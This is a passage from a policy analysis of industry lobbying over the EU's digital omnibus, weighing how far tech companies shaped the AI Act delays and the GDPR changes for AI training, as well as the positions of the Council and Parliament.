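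| Duties for general-purpose models | Two-year pause (EU AI Champions Initiative) | No delay | No delay |
| Registration of systems that providers judge not high-risk | No registration (Dot Europe) | Requirement deleted | Requirement kept, with a shorter form |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Allowed for all AI systems and models (Google, ITI) | Allowed where "necessary" | Allowed where "strictly necessary"; outside high-risk providers, only for bias likely to cause serious harm or illegal discrimination |
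| Machinery | Covered by its own safety law instead of directly by the AI Act | No change | Moved to the Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to follow by August 2028 |

Matching texts show that the Commission proposed changes companies wanted, but not that it did so because companies wanted them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl chose the eight changes themselves and did not systematically count the demands the Commission rejected, such as a delay for general-purpose models. DIGITALEUROPE had also asked for an end to mandatory registration of AI systems, along with the databases, which goes much further than the Commission's proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had both signed the joint letter in November, so they were taking part in the dispute as well as studying it.

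Of the changes, the delay is the easiest to explain without lobbying. Standards and national authorities were late, and some governments had openly asked for more time. These causes partly overlap with lobbying, because companies also lobby governments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a paper that Google sent to the German government and a letter from Dot Europe to the Danish government, though the passages they quote from both concern data protection. Even if no technology company had lobbied the Commission, it would have had good reason to propose some delay in November 2025.

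Late standards do not explain the other two changes. A company can fill in a registration form without a harmonised standard, and ending the registration requirement would have saved it very little. The Commission's general drive to cut paperwork could explain the deletion, but Dot Europe's request is so specific that lobbying probably played some part. The bias rule has a better public argument, because AI systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate. Both the Commission and Google gave that reason.

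On the day of the proposal, the KI Bundesverband (2025), which represents German AI companies, announced that the text included several of its long-standing demands, among them the high-risk delay and lighter registration duties. This is only modest evidence that lobbying influenced the proposal, since associations have good reason to claim credit with their members. It does suggest that the demands came from a wider group than the American companies that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl focus on.

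Parliament and Council then undid much of what most closely matched industry's demands. They kept registration, which they called "crucial" for public accountability, but removed two items from the form, including the provider's summary of why the system is not high-risk. That summary would have been the most useful item to a journalist or researcher checking the claim. They accepted the extension on sensitive data but restored the original Act's stricter test. The January analysis does not cover these changes or the machinery exemption because they came later.

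### Too much delay, or only delay

Many critics thought the omnibus gave away too much. Euronews (2025) reported on the day of the proposal that experts and members of Parliament regretted a retreat from rules that were only a year old. The consumer organisation BEUC, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that the plan would mainly benefit large companies at consumers' expense. Liberties compared deleting the register to letting food companies omit the ingredients list. It also warned that a fake video of a candidate could sway an election while companies still had time to prepare for the labelling rules.

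Parliament and Council partly addressed the objection about the register and shortened the wait for labelling. They did not address the main objection, that people will go longer without protection. If faulty software rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant will not benefit from the Act's rules on bias testing and human oversight. General anti-discrimination laws and the GDPR still apply, but the applicant may never find out that the software was at fault.

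The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that postponing the high-risk rules would also obstruct the bans on the most dangerous systems, such as some kinds of facial recognition in public spaces. The omnibus does not postpone those bans, so any obstruction would have to be indirect.

Industry and some scholars complained that the law only delayed the rules. The KI Bundesverband's managing director, Daniel Abbou, called the proposal a "first ray of hope" for AI companies, and the association looked ahead to further changes through the Commission's planned review of all digital rules. CMS had already called the leaked draft "well short of a wholesale retreat".

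This complaint is largely accurate for Annex III systems. The final law simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, but makers of hiring software will still have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. If those requirements were too vague or expensive in 2025, delaying them does not make them clearer or cheaper. Standards could make them clearer, and under the law, the Commission is supposed to have supporting measures ready "in due time". The requirements will take effect in December 2027 even if those measures are not ready.

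## Data protection changes for AI training

The AI omnibus mostly postponed deadlines, while the data omnibus would change what EU privacy law requires. Technology companies cared most about its provisions on using personal data to train AI models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, almost every company and trade association in the sector lobbied both the Commission and national governments about these provisions.

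### What the GDPR allows today

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. Consent is the best-known ground, but a developer that trains a model on billions of web pages cannot practically ask everyone mentioned in them. Developers therefore often rely on legitimate interest, which requires a three-step test. The company must have a lawful interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the data, meaning it could not reach the same goal less intrusively. Its interest must also outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who can object under Article 21 for reasons specific to their situation.

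Article 9 of the GDPR is stricter about sensitive data. A company may not use such data unless an exception applies, for example because the person gave explicit consent or clearly made the information public. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. This makes compliance difficult for AI developers, because any large collection of internet text contains remarks about people's health or religion, and no filter catches them all.

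In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models. The regulators accepted that legitimate interest can cover training, but only after a case-by-case test. One factor is whether people could reasonably expect the use, given where they published the data and what the company told them. Offering an easy way to opt out can help a company pass the test. The opinion is not binding, and it does not address how Article 9 applies to training data.

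### Meta's training on public posts

Meta paused its first attempt to train AI on Europeans' posts in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its European headquarters are in Dublin. In April 2025 Meta announced it would go ahead using adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and gave users a form to object. The Irish regulator effectively approved the plan. Hamburg's regulator threatened to block it but later dropped the threat, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection rules ‘completely out of control’, Meta tells Government* (2025).

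A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta started the training a few days later. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and could not do so equally well with anonymous data. They also counted in Meta's favour that it used only public posts and that users could object or make their posts private.

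The judges reasoned that people who post publicly about their own health have made that sensitive data public. For remarks about someone else, they thought Article 9's ban would apply only once that person asked Meta to remove the data. This was a generous reading of the article, and it was provisional because the court decided in urgent proceedings.

On the day of the ruling, Meta's chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, wrote to Ireland's justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, that regulators' interpretation of the privacy rules was "completely out of control". Egan cited the Hamburg threat as a reason to reform the GDPR. Egan wrote that the EU's plans for simpler rules offered "a small window of opportunity", and Meta wanted Ireland to argue for the changes with other EU governments.

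### What the Commission proposed

The Commission's new Article 88c would confirm that a company can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The balancing test would remain, and the company would have to collect no more data than it needs, be more open about how it uses the data, and give people an unconditional right to object. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl mention the right to object, but the extract they print ends before these safeguards, which makes the article look more permissive than it is.

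The Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data in Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in Article 9(5). ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes it as covering data that a developer never wanted but cannot fully avoid. The developer would have to take steps not to collect such data and remove any it finds. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

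The third change, to the definition of personal data in Article 4(1), applies well beyond AI. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, a technique called pseudonymisation, and gives the records to an AI company that cannot trace the codes. Under the Commission's text, the records would not be personal data for the company, so the GDPR would not restrict its training on them, even though the hospital could still identify every patient. The records would not become personal data for the company merely because it might later pass them to someone who could identify the patients.

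These changes would have made little difference to Meta's training in 2025. The Cologne court had already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, and a new definition of personal data would not help a company that knows who its users are. Article 9(5) might have been stricter than the ruling, since it would have required Meta to remove sensitive data it found even if nobody had requested it. The proposal would matter more to developers with a weaker case, such as those that collect posts from people who have never used their services.

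The leaked draft of early November 2025 would have limited Article 9 of the GDPR to information that directly reveals something sensitive about a person. A post stating that someone has cancer would have kept its protection, but a series of posts from the waiting room of a cancer clinic might have lost it. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal.

### Who asked for the changes

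Article 88c is close to what two trade associations requested. CCIA Europe wanted the law to "reaffirm the role of legitimate interest" and to go beyond the EDPB's non-binding opinion. DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to strengthen legitimate interest as a legal ground for developing products, including AI models.

DIGITALEUROPE also asked for almost exactly the new definition, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for recipients who cannot reasonably identify anyone. Microsoft's German branch lobbied for a similar change. But the Commission could also draw on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which found that whether pseudonymised data counts as personal can depend on who holds it.

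The Commission's proposal matches industry's requests less closely on sensitive data. Dot Europe wrote to the Danish government that AI models need such data if they are to be accurate, fair and culturally relevant, which is an argument for using it deliberately. The Commission's exception covers only sensitive data that gets in despite efforts to keep it out.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl trace another change, to people's right to see the data a company holds about them, to Google's lobbying of the German government. In a paper dated 16 August 2025, Google urged the government to let companies refuse requests that would take disproportionate effort. In October the government published a position paper on the GDPR that called for limits on this right, and in November the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse it for purposes other than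 data protection. The order of events fits the two groups' account, but the Commission did not adopt Google's wording, and its test is based on the requester's motives rather than the effort required of the company.

In September 2025, at an award ceremony for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, German digital minister Karsten Wildberger said that the government wanted to give AI "the training data it needs". In *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, an investigation for LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, Duffy (2026) argues that Wildberger was mainly serving OpenAI's interests. The speech shows that Wildberger agreed with OpenAI, but a minister responsible for digital industry could have reached that view independently.

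The two groups think insurers mattered more than technology companies on automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people, such as refusing a loan. It exempts decisions necessary for a contract, and the Commission proposed applying this exemption even if a human could have made the decision. Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, had asked for more. It wanted to change Article 22 from an upfront ban into a right that people can invoke. CCIA Europe had complained only that the definitions in several laws overlap.

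### Legal certainty and its critics

Companies argue that they need one clear rule for all 27 countries. The *Open letter to the Council* (2026), from an industry coalition, complains that member states apply the GDPR differently, and cites Draghi in support. Meta faced this problem in 2025, when two regulators at first reached different conclusions about the same plan. *Digital Regulation*, from the international law firm Osborne Clarke, welcomes the AI provisions as clarifications that would add legal certainty without reversing policy.

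Article 88c would solve only part of that problem. Regulators already agree that legitimate interest can cover AI training. Under the new article, they would still have to decide whether a particular company's interest outweighs people's rights, and the regulators in Dublin and Hamburg could disagree again. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, thinks the Commission's AI provisions "miss the mark" and create more problems than they solve.

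Digital rights groups fear that the article would favour companies. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns of a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. A judge could well read the article that way, since legislators rarely add a provision meant to change nothing. The article covers operating AI systems as well as training them, so a company might gain a stronger legal position just by using AI for something it already does.

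In a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected most to the new definition of personal data. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". EDRi (2026) added that legislators should not turn a Court of Justice ruling on very specific facts into a general rule, and that many other EU laws rely on the same definition.

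*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from the IAPP, says the regulators saw no need for Article 88c, while Agence Europe (2026) reported that they supported it as long as it came with safeguards. Both accounts could be right if the regulators thought the article unnecessary but tolerable.

### The Council retreats, then returns

Cyprus chaired the Council's negotiations in the first half of 2026. It began by removing the new definition in a draft dated 20 February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Austria welcomed the removal in March, while Sweden wanted to keep working on a clearer definition, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). France and Poland also backed the removal in separate comments that month, though Poland was open to solving the problem without changing the existing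 definition.

In March, Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official with a "quick question". He had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals and asked for time to discuss it. Duffy, who published the email, treats it as a small part of a much larger campaign, but the email shows only that Meta was following the talks closely and had an official to ask.

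In a second compromise text, dated 15 April, member states opposed Article 88c. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, overstated the effect, because without the article companies could still have relied on legitimate interest under the existing rules, as Meta had. By June, most of what remained of the reform had moved into explanatory passages and future EDPB guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Michael McGrath, the Irish commissioner responsible for the GDPR, blamed the member states for weakening the proposal.

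Ireland took over the presidency of the EU Council in July. Meta had already sent a paper for the Irish presidency, which said the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a "complete overhaul" of the EU's digital rules, as LobbyControl reported. Hundreds of organisations sent the Irish government their wishes, according to The Irish Times' *Meta urges Ireland to block planned EU law* (2026), but few matter as much to the Irish economy as Meta. Two companies, widely understood to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024. In the month its presidency began, more than 50 academics called on Ireland to step aside from digital legislation during its term.

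On 21 September noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, obtained an Irish draft that restored the AI article. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told The Brussels Times that Ireland was going further than the Commission and could not be an honest broker (*Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks*, 2026). Barry Colfer, a researcher at a Dublin think tank, replied that Ireland's position was not unique and reflected a normal division of views in the EU. The newspaper also reported that Germany and other large countries informally supported the idea.

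The Council adopted its position on 21 October. The table compares it with what companies had asked for and what the Commission had proposed.

| Issue | Industry request | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Confirm it in law (CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE) | Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis, with the existing right to object under Article 21 |
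| Sensitive data in training sets | Access for AI development (Dot Europe) | Allowed only where the developer could not avoid it | Allowed only as an incidental remainder, with added safeguards |
| Pseudonymised data | Not personal for recipients who cannot identify people (DIGITALEUROPE) | Narrower definition of personal data | Definition unchanged, but a similar rule in a new Article 25a |
| Access requests | Refusal if the effort is disproportionate (Google) | Refusal if people abuse the right | Easier refusal of unfounded or excessive requests |
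| Cookies | Move the rule to the GDPR or add exceptions (Google, Microsoft) | Rule moved to the GDPR for personal data; websites must respect browser settings | Rule stays where it is, with more exceptions; no duty to respect browser settings |

The Council kept the old definition of personal data but, as Poland had suggested, adopted much of the Commission's idea through Article 25a. Under that article, the hospital's coded records would not be personal data for an AI company that cannot identify the patients. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), they would count as personal data again if the company passed them to someone who can identify the patients, unlike in the Commission's version.

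The Council's text on AI training was more generous to companies than the Commission's, because it replaced the unconditional right to object with the ordinary one. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen argues instead that the balancing test survives, because it is part of the legal ground the article refers to. Cornelißen's reading seems better, but noyb has a point about who would benefit, since permission to train on existing data is worth most to companies that already hold a lot of it, and few of those are European.

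*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia, although noyb and Duffy write that the Council acted with German support. Germany's known objections concerned other matters, including cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it could have supported the AI article while rejecting the package. The text passed without Germany's votes. Ireland wrote the draft, but the draft needed the backing of governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

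### Parliament

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In February 2026 its industry committee appointed Aura Salla, who lobbied for Meta from 2020 to 2023, as its rapporteur on the data omnibus. *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) contains a letter from Transparency International EU and other watchdogs objecting to the choice. A rapporteur drafts the committee's amendments and helps negotiate the final text, so the post carries more influence than many lobbying meetings.

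Those meetings have also drawn criticism. Social Democrats in Parliament called the omnibus unacceptable, while parties further to the right supported it. Meta, which held 38 meetings with far-right members, met four of them in the week of 8 December 2025, mostly about the omnibus. A few days after the Commission presented the omnibus, Google attended a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six members of France's Rassemblement National.

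Vranken said in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* that companies sought out these parties largely because the parties already supported the Commission's plans. If so, the meetings may have done more to organise votes than to change members' positions. The comparison with a single meeting in the previous term also exaggerates the increase, because Parliament did not require all its members to publish their meetings with lobbyists until late 2023.

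Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogue on the data omnibus can begin only after that.
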